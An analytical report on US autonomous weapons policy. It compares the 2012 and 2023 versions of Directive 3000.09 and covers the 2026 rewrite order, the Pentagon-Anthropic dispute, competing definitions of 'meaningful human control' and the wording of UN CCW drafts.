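The rule loosened most clearly for uncrewed boats. In 2012, the exemption for defensive weapons covered only those protecting bases and vehicles with people in them. The 2023 version adds weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels. A weapon on a crewed ship must be intercepting a sudden or massed attack to qualify. A weapon for an uncrewed boat qualifies if it is "defending" the boat, an operator supervises it, and its target is materiel (equipment).

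The practical argument for this is that it would be odd to require a special review for a gun on an uncrewed boat when the identical gun on a destroyer needs none. But the destroyer's gun is exempt because sailors could die while an officer hesitates. That reason doesn't apply to an uncrewed boat, where only the boat would be lost.

The department also widened the exemption for weapons defending bases and crewed vehicles to include "networked defense", where the weapon may be some distance from what it protects. The 2012 version barred exempt defensive weapons from "selecting humans as targets", and the 2023 version lets them target only materiel. Both wordings rule out a gun that picks out individual soldiers, but neither makes clear whether an aircraft with a pilot inside counts only as equipment.

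The 2023 version dropped a rule about lost communications. Under the 2012 version, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle was exempt from approval by the three officials only if it could not choose new targets by itself after losing its link to the operator. The officials could still approve a drone that failed this condition. The 2023 version requires their approval for a weapon with any intended autonomous mode, which would include choosing targets by itself after losing the link. The result is about the same, although designers no longer have an explicit instruction about the jamming of radio links, which is routine in modern war.

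Neither version covers cyber weapons or mines. The 2023 version adds, for clarity, that it doesn't apply to systems that "are not weapon systems". Software that recommends targets to an officer therefore falls outside the directive.

### Reviews, waivers and tests

For weapons that need senior review, the 2023 version is longer and in several respects stricter. Before development, officials must now verify that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding, they must confirm that someone will monitor the weapon for changes in its surroundings, data and use that could make it fail.

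| Clause | 2012 version | 2023 version | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman | About the same |
| Modified weapons | No test for when a change needs a new review | New review if algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially | Stricter |
| Exempt weapons | No record of the reason required | Procurement guidance must require a record | Stricter |
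| Limits on an attack | Time | Time and geographic area | Stricter |
| AI | No separate rules | Ethical principles, tests of robustness, rapid reprogramming | Stricter |
| Result of testing | Measures "will ensure" proper function | Measures provide "sufficient confidence" | Looser |
| Retesting after changes | Every new operating state | As the Pentagon's testing director orders | Looser |
| Requests for a waiver | Three officials, joined by "and" | Any one of four officials | Looser |

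"Sufficient confidence" is a weaker standard than "ensure", but a more realistic one, because no amount of testing can guarantee how a weapon will behave in battle. The discretion over retesting is more concerning because it makes the rule depend on how vigorously the testing office acts. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

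The waiver clause lets the deputy secretary of defense set aside the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 clause expressly excluded the requirement for a legal review of the weapon from the waiver. The 2023 clause drops that exclusion, so the deputy secretary can now waive the three senior officials' duty to verify that the legal review has taken place. The services must still carry out the review itself under a separate paragraph, which the waiver doesn't cover. That paragraph's wording also changed, from saying in 2012 that reviews "should ensure" consistency with the law to saying in 2023 that they "must address" it. "Must" is firmer than "should", but "address" is weaker than "ensure".

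A new working group of officials from across the department supports the reviewers. Horowitz told reporters that the group "doesn't change the approval requirements" and would help assemble the information senior leaders need (Breaking Defense, 2023).

### The critics and the defenders

Human Rights Watch (2023) acknowledged the added design constraints and review requirements but thought the revision missed the chance to fix the original's defects. It objected most to the waivers and ambiguous key terms. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, its usual partner, accepted that the central sentence "recognizes the value of human judgment" but complained that neither version makes clear what an "appropriate level" is.

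The defenders mostly answer that the directive was never meant to do what its critics want. Lauren Kahn, writing in Lawfare soon after the revision, agreed that it was "substantively not that different from the original", but valued it for showing more clearly which systems need closer scrutiny and for balancing speed of adoption against safety. Before the revision, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the think tank CSIS, had found "no need for a broad rewrite". It recommended smaller updates, since one of the three reviewers' jobs no longer existed and newer department terms lacked definitions. Paul Scharre led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive. His walk through the new version, *Noteworthy* (Scharre, 2023), called it the first major policy update since 2012, which suggests that the directive's drafters and critics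 measured change differently.

Both sides think the 2023 version left the basic policy in place, but they disagree about whether that policy was adequate. The defenders of "appropriate" have a good case that no single level of human judgment would work. But an open standard needs someone independent to apply it, and the department reviews its own weapons in private. DefenseScoop (2023) found that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the review or would do so. People outside the department therefore can't tell whether it has ever stopped a weapon for failing to meet the "appropriate" standard.

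Congress has since added some outside oversight. According to the Congressional Research Service, successive defense acts require the secretary to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, to send them a yearly report through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and, under the act for 2026, to tell Congress about any waiver. These duties don't define the standard, but they make it harder for the department to waive its own review without Congress knowing.

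### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3 (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. The memorandum also requires yearly reviews after that update. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle.

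The memorandum says little about what the new text should contain. It calls for weapons policy to respect the chain of command and fit a broader program of faster AI adoption, including "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It never uses the phrase "human judgment", and it mentions "human oversight" only in a complaint that America's competitors have little regard for it. The memorandum does require AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes "and take corrective action as needed", though for a weapon, correction after the outcome may be too late.

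Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona and a Marine Corps combat veteran, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week later. Gallego (2026) warned that hurried changes could lead to attacks on US troops, allies or civilians. He argued that an adversary might even trigger such an accident deliberately to get a host country to expel American forces. He praised the existing directive for keeping autonomous weapons "geographically delimited in use", a requirement added in 2023. He asked for answers within two weeks, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Horowitz was calmer, and told NOTUS that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons.

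Commentators disagreed about how much of the directive to change. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published by Just Security, called for an update to the disputed definitions. CSIS now proposed a larger change in a report that would treat the software-driven kill chain, the whole sequence from finding a target to striking it, as "a weapon system in its own right". That would bring target-recommendation software under the directive.

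In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published in October 2026, Horowitz and Kahn instead separate the choice of targets from the later use of a weapon against them. In their view, software that helps commanders choose targets is not a weapon system, since people decide whether to pass the targets on. This distinction keeps rules written for missiles from being applied to every database. But it assumes that people really make that decision. If they approve nearly every target, the software has in effect chosen the targets without going through any of the directive's tests and reviews.

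Congress may settle part of this itself. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense act that would put the standard and the review process into law. According to Liang, the department would have to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". This goes further than the directive's central sentence, under which weapons have only to allow such judgment. The draft also specifies what systems need:

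- supervision by an operator;
- a way to intervene or end an attack;
- fail-safe mechanisms for manual control;
- enough monitoring data for the people in charge;
- records of how the system selected its targets.

NOTUS reports that the draft would also bar the military from planning attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The standard would apply to planning software as well as weapons, though NOTUS notes that the draft doesn't specify what that judgment would look like. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the bill would also prohibit certain uses and provide for the central collection of incident reports.

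The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. Liang says it is uncertain whether the Senate language will pass the full Congress. Horowitz and Kahn are unenthusiastic about the Senate's "dozens of pages of specific, micro-level regulation", although Horowitz told NOTUS in June that a law on "the centrality of the human" in decisions to use force could make a difference. He appears to want Congress to set the principle in law and leave the details to the department, which would make the word "appropriate" permanent without clarifying what it means.

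### The Autonomous Warfare Command

In a speech on September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced a new military command for drones and robots (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It is meant to bring the services' scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. Under a November 30 memo, the Pentagon is to choose a commander by January 7, 2027, and the command should begin operating by October 1, 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command needs legislation, but otherwise, according to the memo, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

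Vincent's account of the memo doesn't mention senior review, so the 2023 directive is the best guide to whether it would be required. On paper, the directive applies to every combatant command, including the new one, and their commanders may not use an autonomous weapon outside the exemptions without specific approval.

Hegseth wants the new command to have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the Army's or Navy's powers to develop and buy equipment. But the directive assigns the duties of designing, testing and submitting weapons for review to the armed services, the defense agencies and only one combatant command, Special Operations. The new command would need the same duties in writing, and the rewritten directive is the obvious place for them. The Senate bill would also give the command some authority over testing, according to Breaking Defense. Whoever drafts the rules will have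 to decide how much of its own drone testing the command should do, given the pressure on it to field drones quickly.

Frequent software updates would strain the review more than a large number of drones would. The three officials approve a type of weapon, so a thousand identical drones need no more approvals than one. But the 2023 version of the directive requires a new review when the algorithms differ "substantially" from those already approved. If engineers send new software to the drones every week, somebody has to decide each time whether the difference is substantial, and the directive gives no method for deciding.

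### The dispute with Anthropic

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, publicly tested the standard in early 2026. In July 2025 the department had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Liang reports that on January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered that vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models.

Anthropic would not drop its restrictions on two uses, which the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He did not object to such weapons in principle and said that they "may prove critical for our national defense".

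On February 27, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and a district court sided with it in March. In April, an appeals court denied the company's request for a stay, which undid the district court's order, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Horowitz and Kahn think a difference in vocabulary contributed to the rupture between Amodei and the Pentagon. Amodei referred to "fully autonomous weapons", which may not include supervised weapons, whereas the Pentagon's term "autonomous weapon system" does include them.

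The directive and Anthropic's restriction differed in substance. The makers of the drone that searches a wide area for a certain model of launcher might want Claude to identify the launchers. The directive allows this if the drone passes its tests and the three officials approve it twice. A commander would choose the area, the time and the type of target, which could count as an appropriate level of human judgment even though nobody approves the individual strike. Anthropic's restriction would have ruled the drone out whatever the officials thought.

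If Amodei is right about reliability, an honest review should reject the drone too, so the argument was largely about who decides when a model is good enough. The company knows its model's failures better than anyone. The department can answer that elected governments, not suppliers, should decide how a country defends itself, and that its own review exists to judge whether a model is good enough. That answer would be more convincing if outsiders could see the review's results and the deputy secretary could not waive the review.

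The Congressional Research Service says that the Defense Department is not publicly known to be using Claude or any comparable model inside an autonomous weapon, and Horowitz and Kahn doubt that large language models would yet be useful there. The known military uses of these models are in intelligence analysis and planning. According to NOTUS, Claude helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. Because this software is not a weapon system, Directive 3000.09 required neither a senior review nor an appropriate level of human judgment for it. Other rules, including the law of war, still applied to the people who ordered the strikes.

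A company that wanted to avoid Anthropic's fate could accept a softer clause, under which its model may not direct autonomous weapons wherever law or department policy requires human control. This clause would restrict less than its resemblance to Anthropic's restriction suggests, because the 2023 directive never uses the words "human control". The directive mentions "operator control" only in defining semi-autonomous weapons, and a weapon without it is classed as autonomous and goes to the three officials. Department policy would therefore not require human control of the launcher-hunting drone's strike, and the clause would not apply. The clause would add a restriction only if the law of war requires human control, which governments dispute.

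Such a clause could still be useful because it would let a company complain of a breach of contract if the department ignored its own policy. Outsiders have no comparable recourse when the department breaches a directive. If the contract named the January 2023 version, the department would still be bound by that version after adopting a looser directive. However, the company would probably have to complain after the department had broken the policy, because Trump's June memorandum directs agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no supplier can "prevent use of" an AI system on which the armed forces depend.

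Because the clause promises human control where the law requires it, what it covers also depends on Congress. If the Senate's draft becomes law, an autonomous weapon will need a supervising operator and a way to stop it. The clause would then cover both, even though the company did not negotiate for either.

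## Meaningful human control

The US directive leaves the Pentagon to decide how much human judgment is appropriate. The term "meaningful human control" came out of an argument with the British government, which had promised human control of its weapons without explaining what that involved.

In March 2013 Lord Astor, a British defense minister, assured the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". The Ministry of Defence had been less definite in a 2011 doctrine note. Its planners described a drone that finds a certain type of target and reports it to a supervisor, and thought it "only a small technical step" to let the drone fire without human approval. They considered this "entirely legal" as long as the drone's control system properly assessed the principles of international humanitarian law. In *Killer Robots* (2013), Article 36, a British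 NGO concerned with weapons law, compared the two statements and urged the government to commit itself to "meaningful human control over individual attacks".

The campaign group Article 36 expected that somebody would set the parameters of a mission even for a fully autonomous weapon, and regarded that alone as "clearly not sufficient human control". Two months later a minister offered the same safeguard as reassurance, telling the House of Commons that a few defensive systems could run in automatic mode but that "there is always a person involved in setting the parameters" (Parallel Parliament, *Lethal Autonomous Robotics*, 2013).

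In November 2013 Article 36 took the phrase to the CCW. Its memo to delegates, *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), described an operator who "simply pressed a 'fire button' every time a light came on". This operator is in the loop, because the weapon cannot fire without them, but knows nothing about the target and decides nothing. In a briefing on British policy, Article 36 (2015) likewise rejected "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer". It later added that operators need time to judge and a way to act on their judgment. This requirement also excludes someone who notices a mistake too late or has no authority to stop the attack.

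The phrase caught on quickly. In an April 2014 speech, Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called for "meaningful control over each decision to launch a potentially deadly attack". Article 36 (2014) quoted the speech to delegates before the CCW's first expert meeting that May. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, reported in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014) that many states at the meeting welcomed the idea as a basis for discussion, while others thought it needed more work. The institute's researchers found the phrase more precise than the "loop" and less passive than "judgment", the Pentagon's word.

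They also noticed that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks". Human Rights Watch and its Harvard partner, for instance, applied "meaningful human control" to the selection and engagement of targets in *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016). If the phrase didn't say what was being controlled, a government could claim meaningful control because it had designed the weapon carefully, even if nobody considered the particular attack.

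### What would make control meaningful

Article 36's definition of April 2013 has three requirements, which it presented as a minimum:

- Information: the operator and the planners have adequate information about the target area, the reasons why any specific object has come up as a target, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects there.
- Action: a human operator starts the attack by a positive action.
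- Accountability: the people who assess the information and carry out the attack are accountable for the outcome.

These apply to each attack. One attack may hit several objects, but control stops being meaningful if a weapon makes further attacks that each need fresh consideration. In a fuller paper, Article 36 (2016) turned the list into four elements: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information; timely human judgment and action, with "a potential for timely intervention"; and accountability, which now extended to the people who produce and maintain the weapon. It also reasoned that, when surroundings are equally complex, a larger area or a longer period always means less control.

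The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of experts to which Article 36's staff belonged, set a stricter standard in May 2014. A commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the place under attack and be able to react to any change since the attack was planned. The commander must also think actively about the attack, with enough time to deliberate on the target, the need for the attack and its likely side effects, and must have a way to quickly suspend or abort it.

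Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, worked in the other direction, from the ways in which armed forces already control their weapons. They arrived at three components:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons.
- They have enough information to ensure that what they are doing is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
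- Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and the operators have the training to control it.

Horowitz and Scharre preferred Article 36's "adequate" information to ICRAC's "full" awareness and did not require a way to recall the weapon. Scharre had led the drafting of the 2012 directive, and they cited its rules on testing, interfaces and training as examples of ways to keep weapons controllable. Their version of meaningful human control is therefore close to the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment". A month after their paper appeared, their think tank, CNAS (2015), told the CCW that it took no position on whether the concept was useful or necessary.

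In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers of technology Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven asked what makes a person responsible for a machine's actions. They started from a theory of free will under which people are responsible for an act if the mechanism behind it responds to reasons and is their own. They treated a weapon as part of the mechanism through which a commander acts, and derived two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

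Tracking means that the system is "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, however many layers of software lie between the person and the effect. Whether a system meets this condition depends on what it would do if the facts were different. For example, it would register children at the target only if they were there, and it would hold fire if their presence gave the commander a reason to. Good results alone don't show this. The philosophers mention image software that told wolves from huskies only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, so it would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf.

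Tracing means that the system's actions lead back to at least one person who designs, programs, operates or deploys it. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately blame them for those effects. The idea comes from cases like that of a drunk driver, who cannot drive properly at the moment of the crash but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink. Similarly, the person need not be present at the attack. But the same person must understand both the system and their own responsibility. If the programmers know a weapon's limits but leave the responsibility to commanders, and the commanders accept it but overestimate the weapon, nobody meets the condition.

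The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2021) is more concerned with what the weapon may do after launch. The user of an autonomous weapon does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike. In a later position paper, the ICRC (2026) concluded that commanders must ensure in advance that "any and all possible strikes" will be lawful. This requirement covers the whole area and period in which the weapon is active, including changes that a commander could reasonably foresee.

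In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) backed a ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack cannot be "anticipated and limited" as international humanitarian law requires. The ban does not define "meaningful human control", but the ICRC regards realistic testing and predictable functioning as essential to it. The ICRC would also allow the weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, and never people. Since 2021 it has also wanted limits on the duration, area and scale of use, and the ability to intervene and switch the weapon off in time.

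The main disagreement is about when a person has to be in control. ICRAC wants a commander who can still react while the attack is under way. Horowitz and Scharre think the decision to launch can be the last human decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would accept control by a designer who did the relevant thinking years before.

The philosophers and the ICRC also disagree about whether control has to be lawful. The philosophers imagine a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law of war and deliberately uses it for an unlawful attack. On their account, this commander is guilty because he or she has meaningful control. The ICRC's rule would prohibit the attack.

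### Three cases

The following cases are invented, with details chosen to bring out the differences:

- A warship's close-in gun runs in automatic mode on the open sea for twenty minutes, during an expected missile attack. An officer watches and can switch it off.
- An army launches a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it, over an area of 20 by 20 kilometers. It searches for an hour, and nobody can recall it.
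- Software proposes 80 buildings as targets for piloted aircraft. One officer has an hour to approve or reject them, which is 45 seconds each, and sees a location and a score for every building but no reasons.

| Definition | Gun | Munition | Target list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Permitted, if the crew understands the sensors | Doubtful, as there is no way to intervene for an hour | Not permitted, as the officer has no reasons for the targets |
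| ICRAC | Not permitted, as there is no time to deliberate | Not permitted | Not permitted |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Permitted | Permitted if the commander knows enough to judge it lawful | Not permitted unless the officer has other information |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Permitted if the gun responds to the relevant facts and someone understands its limits | Permitted only where its sensors can pick up everything that matters | Depends on the software and on how well the officer understands it |
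| ICRC | Permitted | Permitted against military radars if every possible strike is lawful | Outside the rule |

Supervised defensive guns meet almost every standard of human control, although nobody approves their individual shots. Horowitz and Scharre counted at least 30 countries with such systems. In their view, the human control lies in the rules for using the system, the decision to activate it and the operator's power to turn it off. The advocacy group Article 36 acknowledged the usual argument that the crew understands the sensors and controls where and for how long the gun operates, but it wanted governments to spell out the limits. A gun left on for a week outside a busy port would carry out many attacks based on one decision.

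An off switch is of little use to an officer who doesn't understand the weapon system. In 2003, American Patriot air-defense batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed the pilots. In *Autonomy, "Killer Robots," and Human Control in the Use of Force*, Scharre names incomplete human understanding as a major factor. A weapon that mistook friendly aircraft for missiles would fail the tracking condition, and if nobody was in a position to know about the flaw, it would fail the tracing condition too.

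Whether a commander can vouch for the munition's strikes depends largely on what it searches for. Israel's Harpy searches for enemy radars, and a commander may be able to establish that every radar in a stretch of desert is military. If a munition searches for the heat of vehicle engines, a tractor or a school bus could match its target profile, as Article 36 warned in 2013 about existing weapons with heat sensors. A bus driving at 50 kilometers per hour crosses the area in 24 minutes. The commander's information about the traffic would be out of date before the search was half over, so nobody could vouch for every possible strike.

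The list does badly, even though a person approves every target on it. The officer acts and may be accountable, but does not have the reasons for each target, which Article 36 requires. Horowitz and Scharre let officers rely on other people's decisions, but not on "blind trust", so the list could meet their standard if analysts had already checked the buildings. The ICRC's proposed rule does not apply, because an officer chooses the buildings and the weapon is not autonomous. The officer still has the ordinary legal duty to verify the targets.

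Most of these definitions reverse the order that the older labels suggest. Under those labels, the list would look safest because it has a human in the loop, while the gun has one only on the loop.

### The argument for the phrase and the objections

The case for making meaningful human control a legal requirement, which Article 36 set out most fully in 2016, rests on four premises:

1. Using force without any human control is unacceptable.
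2. A person's presence is not control unless the person understands the situation and can act on that understanding.
3. Existing law does not clearly secure control of that quality.
4. States can define the requirement so that it separates acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones.

Hardly anyone defends a weapon with no human control, so the dispute over the opening premise is about weapons with less control than today's. Suppose soldiers choosing targets on a screen pick the wrong vehicle 5 times in 100, and a new munition does so 2 times in 100. Requiring soldiers to choose the targets would then mean three more wrong strikes in every hundred. *Autonomous control is human control*, a post on the ICRC's blog, presents a legal version of this objection. Attackers must do everything feasible to hit only lawful targets and minimize civilian harm, and in some circumstances they may meet those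 duties by relying on autonomous weapons.

Supporters of the phrase can accept much of this, since ICRAC's standard is the only definition that automatically excludes such a munition. They can also question the figures. A soldier's mistake usually affects one strike, whereas a fault in a program is present in every copy, and Horowitz and Scharre warn that a failing autonomous weapon could attack many wrong targets. An average error rate from tests may miss that risk. But if the munition did better in realistic conditions, even counting rare disasters, protecting civilians would no longer be a reason to prefer the soldiers. The remaining reasons would be moral. One is that someone should answer for each killing. Another, which Article 36 gave in 2013, is that choosing to obey the law has value only for those who are free to break it.

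Critics of the word "meaningful" mostly agree that a person pressing a button on cue is not in control, but they object that the word leaves unclear where control begins. Horowitz and Scharre feared that it could become "an empty platitude" that appears to settle questions it leaves open. Article 36 replied that the word is only a placeholder for a definition that states have to supply, and that "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" or "necessary" would raise the same question. It preferred "meaningful" because the word is general and suggests something more human than an administrative or technical check. UNIDIR added that other IHL terms, such as "unnecessary suffering", have no treaty definition.

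These replies show that an undefined term can be useful, but they also weaken a common criticism of the Pentagon. If "appropriate" would work as well as "meaningful", campaigners cannot fault the US directive for using it. They have to argue that the directive does not require human judgment about each attack, and that the Pentagon alone decides whether a weapon meets the standard.

The comparison with "unnecessary suffering" also makes meaningful human control seem more settled than it is. States have had since the nineteenth century to work out what "unnecessary suffering" covers, partly by banning particular weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* found the content of meaningful human control "far from settled" even among its supporters. One proposal for settling it, in Cook's *Taming Killer Robots*, published by the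 US Air Force's university, is to test each weapon on three factors: time, geography and discernment.

The British government held in 2013 that existing legal rules were sufficient. The text of Additional Protocol I gives this view good support. It addresses its rules on precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who must verify the target, weigh the expected harm to civilians and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. Only people can bear such duties. Horowitz and Scharre describe two schools of thought on what "meaningful human control" would add. One regards it as a principle for designing and using weapons so that they can comply with existing law. The other regards it as a separate requirement, which could make a weapon illegal even if it met every existing rule.

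Article 36 agrees that the law presupposes human judgment, but points out that the law ties this judgment to "an attack" without limiting how large an attack may be. A strike on a group of armored vehicles in one valley is clearly an attack, and a commander can know the valley. If the vehicles are scattered across a province and the weapon searches for them for a week, a government might still call this one attack and ask for only one judgment, from a commander who has little idea what the weapon will encounter. The wording of the legal duty would be the same, but it would require much less thought about each strike.

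The British doctrine note supports this worry, because its planners read existing law as allowing a drone to attack without human authorization. The law may assume human judgment, but that is not enough to protect the quality of that judgment. A treaty that added the words "meaningful human control" would have the same weakness unless it also limited the area and time in which a weapon could operate.

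In 2014, Scharre challenged the last premise by applying ICRAC's minimum standards to existing weapons. He wrote that, interpreted strictly, the standards would ban "virtually every weapon since the invention of the catapult". Nobody can call back a stone in flight, and commanders have never had full awareness of a target area.

This objection is decisive against ICRAC's wording but much weaker against a standard of "adequate" information. An abort command could also prevent very little in the case of a stone, which flies for only a few seconds toward a place the thrower has chosen. Article 36 treats the ability to intervene as more important when the flight is longer and the area larger.

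Armed forces themselves have often wanted more control over such weapons. Britain's Brimstone missile can search for tanks on its own, but in Afghanistan the rules of engagement required a person to monitor it until impact, according to research that Article 36 cites. In the 1990s, the US Navy withdrew a missile that searched for Soviet ships by itself. Officers told Scharre that the Navy had never really understood how to use it, since crews didn't know where to fire unless they already had a ship's location. The newer version of the Harpy has a person in the loop. Scharre expects jamming to create pressure for less control, because a weapon that loses contact with its operator must either keep to preset targets or choose new ones by itself.

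A definition can also be too permissive. Horowitz and Scharre derived theirs from weapons already in use, so those weapons were almost certain to meet it. Article 36 wanted states to examine existing weapons as well. It complained in 2014 that neither manufacturers nor governments had published which civilian objects match the target profiles of munitions that search an area for hot engines. States that assumed all current weapons were under meaningful control would not ask which objects those are.

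### How advocates use the phrase in 2026

By then the UN drafts had replaced the phrase with a compromise, but campaigners still used the original. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered to the expert group in March, Stop Killer Robots argued that people can be meaningfully responsible for a weapon only if they have meaningful control over it. The coalition named users' "functional understanding" of the system as a key component of this control. In November, the headline of the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) warned that states must act to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force". UN Secretary-General António Guterres left out "meaningful" when he condemned machines that take lives "without human control and judgement", as Al-Monitor (2026) reported.

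Early in 2026, Human Rights Watch asked for a ban on systems that by their nature rule out meaningful human control. It was equally willing to use the UN draft's phrase, "context-appropriate human judgment and control", and added that "the characterization is more important than the specific term". Article 36 had similarly given delegates several other adjectives for the same idea in 2014.

Human Rights Watch was much less flexible about a passage that had disappeared from the draft. The passage would have had states ensure that the effects of these weapons were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for using them. According to the ICRC, the July 2026 draft instead required these four qualities of the weapons' operation and functioning. The difference matters because a munition that homes in on hot engines may function as designed and still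 hit a bus, which its user did not expect. The draft's separate ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit would cover much of that gap, and the ICRC listed it among the parts that states had to keep.

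## The UN's compromise phrases from 2014 to 2025

Many delegations at the CCW's first expert meeting in 2014 liked the phrase "meaningful human control", but a few firm objections kept it from becoming an agreed standard there. Successive chairs looked for phrases that every government would accept, and the early phrases required very little of anyone. From 2024 the drafts set out specific limits on weapons, while the wording on control kept changing.

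### Human element, interaction and responsibility

In its first report, in 2017, the group concluded that the "human element in the use of lethal force" needed further consideration, according to Digital Watch. The phrase only names a topic, so governments that want a person to approve every strike can discuss it, as can those that would settle for one order at the start of a campaign.

The group drafted ten principles in 2018 and adopted them in 2019 with an eleventh. One of the original ten requires that "human responsibility" for decisions on the use of weapons be retained, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. This principle determines who is accountable for an attack but does not give that person the power to stop it.

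Under the principle added in 2019, "human-machine interaction" should ensure that any use of LAWS complies with international law. Loading a target profile into a weapon and watching its video feed, ready to abort, both count as interaction. How much interaction a weapon needs depends partly on the operational context, an idea later expressed in the phrase "context-appropriate".

Delegations came closer to a standard in a separate 2019 conclusion, which called human judgment "essential" to lawful use. They used the Pentagon's preferred word, "judgment", but did not specify how much was needed or when. The chair's summary of the next round of talks, which ended in April 2021, was firmer. It listed, as a possible point of agreement, a duty on states to ensure that a human operator or commander "exercises judgement over the operational context", partly by constraining the weapon. But the delegations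 could not agree on a substantive report, so this remained the chair's suggestion.

The consensus text of 2022 contained much less. Delegations had submitted ten working papers, including a draft treaty from eleven states and a list of good practices from the United States, Britain and four other countries. According to the *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (GGE on LAWS, 2022), they then spent most of the final week on the report itself. The report's one new sentence on the role of people restates an existing obligation that humans responsible for "the planning and conducting of attacks" must comply with IHL.

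In 2023 the group agreed that states should restrict the types of targets a weapon can engage and the duration and scope of its operations, and must not deploy a weapon that cannot comply with international law. These limits probably strengthen human control more than the three earlier general phrases, because they narrow what a weapon can encounter after launch.

### Where "context-appropriate" came from

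The most likely source of "context-appropriate" is British policy. In 2013 Lord Astor assured Parliament that the operation of weapons would "always be under human control". In June 2022 the Ministry of Defence published a policy on military AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, which called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Either real-time supervision or operating limits set in advance could meet this standard.

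The new wording is looser. It replaces "always" with a standard that varies with the context, and "involvement" is weaker than "control". For example, a passenger who types a destination into a driverless taxi is involved in the journey but doesn't control the car.

What Britain allowed itself to do probably changed less. By 2013 British officials had already accepted that some weapons could attack without a person approving each strike. The 2022 policy stated this openly, but few of Lord Astor's listeners could have guessed it from his assurance. Neither the assurance nor the policy was law.

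The British phrase appeared almost unchanged in the GGE's draft of July 2024, which refers to "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement". According to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2025), Finland's delegate also preferred "context appropriate human involvement" in March 2025 and noted that the UK had said something similar the day before. Other governments had reached the same idea separately, including the United States, which had argued since 2018 that the right level of human judgment varies.

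By November 2024 the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had combined several governments' preferences in the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgement". It included both the term favoured by supporters of human control and the Americans' preferred word, "judgement". Finland accepted the phrase because it considered "context-appropriate" a necessary caveat to "human control". Sweden thought the phrase captured both the need for meaningful human control and the need to adapt to circumstances.

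Varella (2025) reported in *Disarmament is Always the Smartest Choice*, written for the disarmament monitor Reaching Critical Will, that most delegations wanted to keep the chair's phrase or something like it, while others wanted to delete it. Australia called the phrase "a pragmatic compromise" and rejected "meaningful human control" as vague. Portugal would have been content with "human control" alone. South Korea saw no consensus and agreed with the United States that the phrase should be "control and human judgment", though it offered "human judgment and control" as an alternative.

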